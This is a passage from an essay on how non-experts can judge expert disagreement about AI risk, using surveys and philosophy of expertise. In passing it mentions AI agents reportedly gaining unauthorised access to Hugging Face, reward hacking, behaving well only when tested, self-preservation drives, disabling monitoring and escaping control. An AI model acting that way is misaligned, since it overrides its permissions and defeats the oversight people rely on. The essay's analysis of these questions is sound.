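| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

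The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they differ a lot on whether people could switch such an AI off anyway. If these few answers are typical, much of the disagreement is about containment, where a security engineer may know more than an AI professor or an alignment specialist.

Field reports two clusters of opinion, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected AIs to remain tools without goals of their own also tended to think the risks overstated, to trust the off switch and to want AGI sooner. People who expected self-preservation drives tended to take catastrophic risk more seriously, and those with this outlook knew more safety terms. Field found the clusters by linking any two answers with a correlation of at least 0.25, so they show which opinions tended to go together, not that the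 experts fall into two camps. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

At least 37% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, though Field's abstract mistakenly gives the figure as 21%. Participants rated their knowledge of each term as "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well". For instrumental convergence, 21% chose one of the two highest levels and 16% chose "know a little". The other 63% chose one of the two lowest levels, and some of them had heard of the term, so the true figure is probably a good deal higher than 37%.

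The share in the two lowest levels was smaller for the alignment problem, at 33%. It was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% rated their knowledge of empirical risk minimization at one of the two lowest levels. That is the textbook term for adjusting a model to reduce its average error on the training data, which most people who work in machine learning do routinely. And 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is much of the idea of instrumental convergence, though far fewer claimed to know that term well.

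Yampolskiy's argument holds only if specialists' ignorance of the terms explains their lack of worry, and Field thinks it may. Among participants who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, here about 5%. With a sample of 111, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.05 and −0.40.

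The handful of safety researchers could account for most of it. They rated the statement about overstated risks about 1.8 points lower than the academics and industry staff did. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity, with the five levels numbered 0 to 4, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. (Both numbers are guesses.) When two groups differ in this way, the difference alone produces a correlation of

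*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂ / (*s*₁ × *s*₂),

where *p* is the smaller group's share of the sample, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the gaps between the groups on the two measures, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations. With seven safety researchers among 86 people, this gives 0.081 × 0.919 × 2 × (−1.76) / (1.3 × 1.19), or about −0.17. Familiarity and concern could be almost unrelated among everyone else, and Field would still have found something close to −0.23.

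A correlation also doesn't show which thing causes the other. Reading about instrumental convergence may worry people, or worried people may look for arguments like it. People could also pick up both the worry and the vocabulary from friends who talk about AI risk.

The survey did include a small experiment on this question. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the programmer Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and no text clearly worked better than the others. Only 87 people continued past the reading, and five minutes with an excerpt teaches people little, so the experiment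 could easily have missed a real effect. Still, it was the only part of the survey that could have shown ignorance causing complacency, and it produced no clear evidence of that.

Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so the builders have some grounds to make the same complaint about them.

### Why agreement among safety researchers is weak evidence

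Many people go into AI safety because they already think AI may be dangerous, so most of them would probably agree that it is dangerous even if it weren't. Philosophy has a well-documented example of this selection effect. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about one in seven accepted or leaned towards belief in God, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion it was about seven in ten. Those specialists know the arguments best, but they are also people who thought God was worth studying for a living.

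A safety researcher's worry is weak evidence if most safety researchers would be worried either way. Suppose 90% of them would be worried if AI were going to be hard to control, and 80% would be worried if it weren't. Someone who thinks the chance is 20%, and then hears that a particular safety researcher is worried, should raise that estimate only to about 22%. Hearing the same from a hundred safety researchers shouldn't help much either, because nobody knows the two percentages well enough to tell which one the hundred responses match.

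Changes of mind would be better evidence. If people who join the field worried often leave it reassured, or if people who join for the interesting mathematics often become frightened, that suggests the literature affects readers' views. Field surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether they changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio both became alarmed after decades of building neural networks, but they are only two people.

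Selection also affects who works at AI companies. People convinced that AI will end in disaster are less likely to take jobs making it more capable, although some do so in the hope of making it safer. Those who take these jobs are therefore less worried than average, even apart from the influence of their salaries, which Yampolskiy regards as an unquestionable conflict of interest.

### Institutions, markets and politics

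Mueller's objection applies to both safety researchers and builders. In a January 2026 news release from Georgia Tech, he says computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". The release describes his paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion. *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), from the Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, presents an earlier version of the paper as an attack on three fallacies, including the idea that a machine can have general intelligence and the tendency to attribute human traits to machines.

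Some history supports his complaint about computer scientists. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI has since become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about neural networks, but his forecast also depended on how hospitals work.

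Mueller's field is regulation, and he is persuasive when he stays within it. He points out that AI in medicine and AI that copies other people's writing raise different problems, and that countries already have different laws and agencies to handle them. For example, a drug regulator doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to keep a bad system out of hospitals.

He is less persuasive about the machines. He says nobody can agree on what general intelligence is, which is true, but AI agents broke into Hugging Face without an agreed definition. He also argues that apparent disobedience comes from inconsistent instructions, and gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to circle the course collecting points instead of finishing the race. He considers this a glitch that programmers can correct, but a safety researcher would call it reward hacking, which worries people precisely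 because it can happen without a machine rebelling.

Mueller compares such glitches to the behavior of regulated companies that obey the rules but still cause harm. The comparison is good, but it supports his opponents, because regulators often discover a loophole only after the damage is done, and the company then fights the correction. Mueller replies that a machine, unlike a company, can simply be reprogrammed. That is true as long as somebody notices the problem in time and still has access to the machine, and the two sides disagree about whether those conditions will be met.

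Mueller's remaining arguments, which are further from public policy, are that an AI would need robots and its own power supply to escape human control, and that physics limits how much a machine can compute. Yampolskiy's earlier paper contains replies to both. An AI with internet access could pay people to act for it, and a physical limit on intelligence is reassuring only if it is near the human level, which Mueller would need to show.

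Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to dismiss as outsiders, since both are computer scientists at Princeton. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. Factories took around forty years to get much benefit from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be similarly gradual, even if the underlying methods improve quickly.

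"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people allow it to affect. The paper predicts that organisations will try a system on small tasks before trusting it with important ones, and that markets and regulators will punish those that don't. It also argues that engineers have many tools besides alignment, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on access.

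All this describes how careful organisations treat risky equipment, and anyone predicting a takeover needs to explain why it would stop working. A likely explanation is that a system could behave well during a trial because it recognised that it was being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. They may be right, but then their forecast about institutions depends on engineers solving it, and whether engineers can do so is a machine learning question. The July break-in is also awkward for their view, because OpenAI's agents used their own capabilities to gain access to Hugging Face that OpenAI had never granted. However, people found out and senators started discussing liability, which is roughly how countries respond to accidents with a normal technology.

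People who study institutions may well underrate AI because almost everything they have studied, such as electricity in factories, stayed where people put it and could not act on its own to get out.

### Epistemic trespassing

These people accuse one another of what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), he applies the term to experts who pass judgment in another field, where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident answers to another field's questions, but not to their looking into those questions.

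Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields, and Ballantyne calls these hybridized. His example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which geologists, climatologists and others study. The claim that AI will be hard to control, and the argument around it, draw on at least as wide a mix of fields, so almost everyone with a confident opinion about the whole is judging some part of it outside their expertise.

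Computer scientists go beyond their expertise when they predict that competition will make companies ignore warnings. Philosophers do the same when they reason about a trained network as though it were an ideal agent with one fixed goal. Economists also do this. In 2024, for example, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the average saving, but that share depends on what AI systems will be able to do, which is a question outside economics.

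Ballantyne considers three defences that people might offer for judging questions outside their own field, and all three have appeared in the AI debate. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. Mueller comes close to this in calling AGI an illusion, which would mean that engineering expertise isn't needed to explain it. The second is that they already have conclusive evidence. Yampolskiy writes that some would call the possibility of somebody deliberately building a dangerous AI an undeniable argument against scepticism. Ballantyne thinks people with conclusive evidence should be able to explain why the disagreement continues. That is easy to explain here, because sceptics can accept that such an AI is possible and still doubt that anyone could build it or that it would be unstoppable.

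Ballantyne expects the most common defence of trespassing to be that the trespasser's skills carry over, as programmers say their exact thinking does. Skills sometimes do carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But they knew that the second task also involved water. Someone who reasons from electricity or ordinary software to AI needs to know that the two are alike in the relevant way, which is usually the point in dispute.

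People can also apply a skill to a problem it doesn't fit. Researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters of the children worked out a number.

Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field or be less confident. They can also make conditional statements. A security engineer can say that an agent with a certain level of access could disable its own monitoring, and leave others to judge whether a company would grant that access. The advice applies to both extremes, so Yampolskiy should lower his estimate from 99% and LeCun should raise his from roughly zero, though Ballantyne doesn't say by how much.

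His principle applies only to experts who recognise that they are trespassing. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that a good account must also explain what is wrong when experts trespass without realising it. LeCun presumably believes that the safety of AI systems is part of his own field, and it would be odd to disagree, since he helped to invent those systems.

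In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides who is trespassing on another field. In the AI debate, the parties mostly decide for themselves. Yampolskiy treats AI safety as the relevant expertise, which excludes Mueller, and Mueller treats it as the study of society, which excludes most computer scientists. The word "squatting" suggests that people can also claim a question as their own without being better qualified to answer it than anyone else. Nobody has yet shown by a record of correct predictions that their field is better qualified than others to judge superintelligence.

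Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they avoid doing it alone. For example, a machine-learning researcher could check an economist's assumptions about AI capability, and the economist could check the researcher's assumptions about companies. This should catch many simple mistakes. But the economist still has to choose a researcher, and LeCun would offer very different corrections from Hinton. Ballantyne admits that he hasn't solved this problem. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, has proposed some tests for choosing between experts.

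## The case for judging the experts instead of the arguments

Goldman's tests are for people who rely on experts instead of working a question out for themselves. Two other philosophers have argued that relying on experts is usually more rational.

### Why deference can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, although he has done none of the research. He struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he may never be able to follow the evidence for relativity. He argues that these beliefs are still rational, because someone can have good reasons to think that another person has good reasons for a belief. If only first-hand evidence counted, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since nobody can check more than a tiny part of what it knows.

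Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. A neural network specialist who talks about AI escaping from a sandbox is likewise taking a security engineer's word for part of the claim.

Hardwig thinks non-experts may raise objections but must let the experts decide whether the objections are any good. Non-experts will sometimes have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to them. He makes an exception when non-experts have reason to think an expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues.

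Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three ways of approaching a public controversy: adopting the view most experts hold, weighing the arguments oneself, and suspending judgement. If one instrument is right 80% of the time and another 60%, nobody would choose the second, and Huemer thinks this is still true when the second instrument is one's own mind. When experts agree, people who weigh the arguments themselves will either reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, or reach a different one and probably be wrong.

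He also raises a problem for professors who tell students to think for themselves. Suppose a student passes a course in critical thinking, then studies a hard question in ethics and reports an answer. Few professors would accept that answer on the student's word. But if professors don't find the student's method reliable enough to trust, it is hard to see why the student should.

Huemer objects to the compromise of consulting the experts while also weighing the arguments oneself. He says that one's own impression should count for very little beside so many better-informed ones, and that people tend to give it far too much weight. The marketing professionals who missed flaws in an AI's sales analysis support his view to some extent, since they were trying hard. But his argument assumes that people can find out what the experts think without first studying the subject. That is easy enough with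 evolution, but harder with AI, where people disagree about who the experts are.

Huemer also allows a narrow exception for bias. It applies only when the question is fairly easy for anyone who thinks about it carefully and many of the experts have failed to make a serious effort. Possible bias among experts isn't enough, because ordinary people are biased too.

When experts disagree, neither philosopher has much to offer. Hardwig says that non-experts should suspend belief or, if they can't, admit that they are choosing on a nonrational basis. Huemer also recommends suspending judgement, because an amateur is unlikely to correctly answer a question that experts can't settle. Legislators have to vote on AI bills even if they follow this advice.

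### How each side answers the other

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses the novice/expert problem, the difficulty of choosing between disagreeing experts when one lacks their knowledge. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. To judge experts, Goldman suggests looking at their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

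Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice can't check them. But a novice can still watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. Goldman warns against confusing this with fluency, since a well-coached witness can also sound well informed.

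An exchange in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* shows how hard it is to tell who is winning the argument. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests a superintelligent system could trick someone into making a deadly virus. Nate Soares thinks it might not need a person if it could run an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, says the ingredients must come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof.

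Each side makes a point that the other hasn't fully answered. Soares responds to the objection that software can't act in the physical world, and Xing responds to the idea that designing a virus is as good as making one. However, Xing describes how hard the work is now, and the dispute is about systems that would be much better at it. Khlaaf's demand is fair when a forecast gives no mechanism or date. It has less force against the claims about training and testing, which researchers can investigate in existing systems.

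This kind of evidence is therefore more useful for comparing individual debaters than for comparing the camps. Mueller replied that people can always reprogram a machine, ignoring the obvious objection that they might no longer have access to it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor at least discussed deception. That gives a listener some reason to trust them over Mueller, though all three are sceptics.

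### How many experts agree

The largest body of opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey. The researchers answered in December 2024 and the results appeared in September 2026, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The 1,489 people who answered the question about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment gave a mean probability of 18% and a median of 10%. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

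These numbers don't settle who is right, but they do contradict two common claims. At least half of those who answered put the risk at 10% or higher, so concern is not confined to a fringe, and most experts do not expect disaster.

The question also differs slightly from the claim that AI will be hard to control. AI could be hard to control without destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, and an AI that follows instructions could cause a catastrophe because its owner wanted one.

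Only about a tenth of the people invited took part. If the others would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 5, or about 6%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows what the people who didn't respond would have said.

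The answers are also nearly two years old and predate the Hugging Face break-in. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They could favour that for other reasons, such as concern about jobs, so the survey doesn't show that most of them think AI will be hard to control.

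Individual experts' figures are even harder to count because the experts answered different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the estimates of Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Smartmania reports the estimate of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The group estimate in the last row is from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds.

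| Who | Estimate | Outcome and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction, no period reported |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction, no period reported |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Panel of 272 experts | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | A catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if business continues as usual |

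A financial loss of $100 billion would be a disaster, but it is far less severe than extinction, so the panel's figures can't support Williams's. Figures also change as people repeat them. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate correctly in the body, but the summary at the top changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", a much shorter time.

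The nearest thing to a joint statement is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs with the backing of about 30 governments. The first edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The later surveys don't suggest that they have since come to agree.

### Why agreement may add nothing

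Even a large majority of experts might not be much evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, hearing the same view from a thousand followers gives the novice no further evidence.

Goldman proves this with probabilities. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' believing it. The strength of their combined testimony is

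P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The first fraction on the right is the evidence from the first expert alone, and the second is what the second expert adds. A perfect follower agrees with the first expert whether the claim is true or false, so the second fraction is 1/1. Someone who follows the first expert 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, contributes 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. The second expert's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

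Whether experts form their views independently can make a big difference to how much their agreement should count. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and an expert is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. If the expert says the claim is true, the listener's estimate should rise to about 43%. A second, equally reliable expert who agrees independently should raise it to about 69%, but one who merely follows the first should leave it at 43%.

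*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case, in which researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of AI Impacts' questions. The 10% figure matches the median in AI Impacts' latest survey. But developers train these models on much the same text, including a great deal of writing about AI risk and earlier surveys, so their answers may add hardly anything to what people had already written.

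Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and says its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be informative in at least one way. If they chose their leader carefully from among several, their choice is evidence that the leader is reliable, which a novice may not have known. So a novice should ask how people came to agree as well as whether they agree.

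AI experts often came to agree by reading the same things. Many safety researchers have read the same essays and used the same forums, while many sceptical academics learned the subject from one another. Signatures need the same caution, because people who signed the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, or put their names to the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI), each endorsed a shared text. They may have reached their views separately, but we can't tell from the number of names.

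Smartmania also describes interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Several talked openly about extinction. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews show that some people inside the companies talk this way but are weak evidence of how many do.

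### Credentials and interests

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement. A doctorate certifies that someone has mastered what established people in the field consider fundamental, so it is only as reliable as the field. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that the holder can train a network, because trained networks visibly work. Universities have no comparable basis for certifying that someone can control superintelligence.

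People in both camps have similar credentials. Khlaaf and Paul Christiano both worked on safety at OpenAI, and Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Credentials are more useful for deciding whom to believe about one part of the argument. Xing's doctorate in microbiology is a strong reason to trust him about assembling a virus, but no reason to trust him about what training does to a system's goals.

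To show how interests can affect experts' conclusions, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since an interest can influence which questions people ask and how they describe a mixed result.

It is hard to tell whether AI companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate the dangers of AI or to play them down. A company benefits when customers think its product is powerful, which is why some people regard warnings of extinction as advertising, but it doesn't obviously benefit when customers think the product may kill them. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Jacob Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that executives use milder language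 in the press. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, by contrast, encouraged viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

Outside the companies, people at nonprofits that campaign on AI risk need donors who are worried about it. Hanania's essay on which experts to trust carries an advertisement for Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers.

It helps to ask whether a statement goes against the interests of the person making it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Hubinger still works there, and telling the public that the industry may kill everyone seems unlikely to please an employer. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the risk. That may be true, but anyone in his position would like to believe it. Rohin Shah, who is less worried, gives a 90% chance that things will go well by default. His estimate is more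 credible because he is a safety researcher and it makes his own field look less urgent.

A few of the warnings do better on this test than most of the reassurances. But the test measures sincerity, and Coxon can be sincere and still be wrong.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2001 few people could check a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such forecasts right, a novice can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy.

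Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner than that. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. Amodei said that systems better than almost all people at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that deadline hasn't passed yet.

Academic researchers' forecasts haven't been much steadier. In the 2023 survey by Sandkühler and colleagues, participants gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. People should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a forecast that moves 13 years in a single year is too unstable to rely on.

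All of these forecasts are about capability. Someone could correctly predict what every new model can do and know nothing about whether people will be able to control it. Both camps have a mixed record of predictions about controlling weaker systems and no record with systems much more capable than people, so a layperson can't use track records, the evidence Goldman values most, to choose between them.

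*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes a more pessimistic view than Goldman of whether novices reliably reach better-justified judgments by weighing up rival experts. That pessimism looks partly right for the claim that AI will be hard to control, since none of Goldman's five kinds of evidence clearly separates the experts who accept the claim from those who reject it.

### Whether AI control is a cognitive island

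In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it takes expertise in the field to recognise an expert. Novices are in the most trouble in such fields. To be a cognitive island, a field must offer novices no test of their own for expertise and have no links to another field that does have such a test.

Aeronautical engineering is not an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics fails the first test because outsiders can't tell a good result from nonsense, but nuclear engineers depend on it and their reactors work. Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality and aesthetics. A cruel person won't recognise good moral advice, and few other fields depend on a jazz critic's judgments.

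On an island, mistakes can compound. People with slightly wrong ideas choose advisers who share them, the advisers make the ideas worse, and the next choice of adviser is worse still. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Someone who starts out thinking that AI is just autocomplete will find LeCun sensible, while someone who starts out thinking that intelligence always seeks power will find Yampolskiy sensible. Each may then rely on that expert to recommend other experts.

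People without a computing background can check some claims about AI control themselves. Anyone can see whether a chatbot follows instructions, and news of the Hugging Face break-in reached people who have never written code. Novices can also check some technical forecasts against the outcome. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, which a novice can compare with the actual result in January 2027.

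The part about superintelligence is much less connected to results that people can check. The main way to test it would be to build such a system, and if the pessimists are right, nobody could use what the test showed. It is linked to ordinary machine learning, which has many visible successes, but that link depends on whether today's systems resemble later ones, which the experts dispute.

Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can check, but only with difficulty. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, which compares fairly well with AI. Outsiders could have found signs of trouble in the mortgage market, but checking was hard work, and many of the people they would have asked were making money from that market. People outside AI should therefore choose advisers from more than one camp, and prefer those who commit to predictions about the next year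 or two.

### Epistemic modesty and its critics

In October 2017 Gregory Lewis, a British doctor who also works on biological risks, published an essay called "In defence of epistemic modesty". It extends Hardwig and Huemer's position to everyone, including experts. Lewis distinguishes a person's own impression of a question from what that person should believe all things considered. He argues that in deciding what to believe, people should give their own impression the same weight as the opinion of any equally good judge, and less weight than the opinion of a better one. He still wants people to form and report their impressions, because otherwise there would be no opinions to pool.

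Yudkowsky's short book *Inadequate Equilibria* appeared a few weeks later and attacks this kind of modesty. He argues that whole professions can leave a known mistake in place because nobody with the power to correct it would gain by doing so. He isn't an economist, but he had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and he felt vindicated when the bank changed course and the economy improved. He also treated his wife's winter depression with far more light than the usual lamps provide. This seemed to work, and he couldn't find any researcher who had tried it.

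Yudkowsky chose the few successes he cites, so they don't show how often such reasoning works. Lewis could reply that many people believe they have caught the experts in an error and most of them are mistaken. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that modesty doesn't restrain the people who need it most, because cranks will count themselves among the better judges.

Yudkowsky and Lewis are closer on AI than they seem. Yudkowsky thinks people can very rarely outdo a whole field by original research, but can quite often pick the right side in a dispute between experts if they can follow the arguments. The dispute over whether AI will be hard to control is of this kind, so nobody has to defy all the experts to take a side. Lewis would ask why a person who takes a side should be nearly certain of it when equally able people have taken the other. That question is as awkward for Yudkowsky, who is close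 to certain of catastrophe, as it is for LeCun.

### What to believe when experts split

For a person who has to act, following Hardwig and Huemer's advice to suspend judgement means giving the control claim a probability somewhere between the experts' extremes. The advice doesn't justify ignoring the risk, just as having no opinion on whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't justify eating it.

A simple way to get a single estimate from several experts is to average theirs. If nine doctors put the risk of death from an operation at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, a patient who has no idea which doctor is right should use the average, 5.9%, rather than the median, 1%. Likewise, a novice who trusts everyone in AI Impacts' survey equally should start from the mean of 18%, not the median of 10%, and then probably lower it because so few people replied.

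Trusting one expert more than another changes the combined estimate less than one might expect. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, as Irving does, and another puts it at 0.1%. A novice who thinks the sceptic is nine times as likely to be right still arrives at about 5%. To get below 1%, the novice would have to give the worried expert less than 2% of the weight. Near-certainty of disaster is just as hard to justify. To reach 90% by combining Yampolskiy's 99% with a sceptic's 1%, a novice would have to give Yampolskiy more than nine-tenths of the weight.

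Another respectable way to combine estimates is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer to ordinary averaging. With equal weight on estimates of 50% and 0.1%, this method gives about 3%, while ordinary averaging gives 25%. That eightfold difference matters a good deal for policy, although even a 3% chance of catastrophe would be alarming in any other industry. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, takes a similarly intermediate view, concluding that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

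The lower estimates can mislead when used to argue against regulation. A comment accompanying Hanania's essay points out that some optimists may expect governments to restrict the technology before it becomes dangerous. If so, their low figures already assume the laws that a legislator is considering voting against. Williams states the condition his estimate depends on, and a non-expert can ask others to state theirs.

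Goldman's evidence slightly narrows the range of weights a novice could reasonably give each expert. To decide whether the sceptic deserves half the weight or nine-tenths of it, the novice will eventually have to look at the sceptic's arguments.

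## The case that outsiders can judge much of the argument themselves

A reader who can check an argument thoroughly has little need to know who made it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each say something surprising about rocks. If that is all they say, a listener should believe the geologist. But if both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist has hardly any advantage.

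The term "screens off" in the title comes from probability theory. One fact screens off another when, once the first is known, learning the second doesn't change the probability of a third. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and, while running, gives a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. If they then see the sprinkler running, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects their estimate.

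Arguments take the place of the sprinkler. If a claim is true, there will usually be good arguments for it, and experts who know those arguments will tend to believe it. A listener who hears only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments probably exist. A listener who already has the arguments doesn't need that inference, so

P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument).

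The equation holds only if the reader understands every step and the author has presented everything that supports the conclusion. Even then, Yudkowsky says experts have a small advantage, because they are more likely to know of evidence against the claim and because judging a single step may require intuitions that come from thirty years of work.

An early commenter objected that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and that the arguments people give are often a small part of what convinced them. Another commenter wrote in 2024 that popular cranks do well against experts because listeners wrongly believe they understand enough to judge. Yudkowsky apparently made an exception for global warming, because he thought so many observations bear on it that someone checking them on their own would do even worse than someone trying to pick the right authority.

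The arguments about controlling AI are easier to read through than climate science, because there is much less data and the main reasoning fits into a few essays. But people who have spent years training models also rely on their experience, and a reader who knows only their essays can't tell how far to trust that experience.

### How much a lay reader's approval is worth

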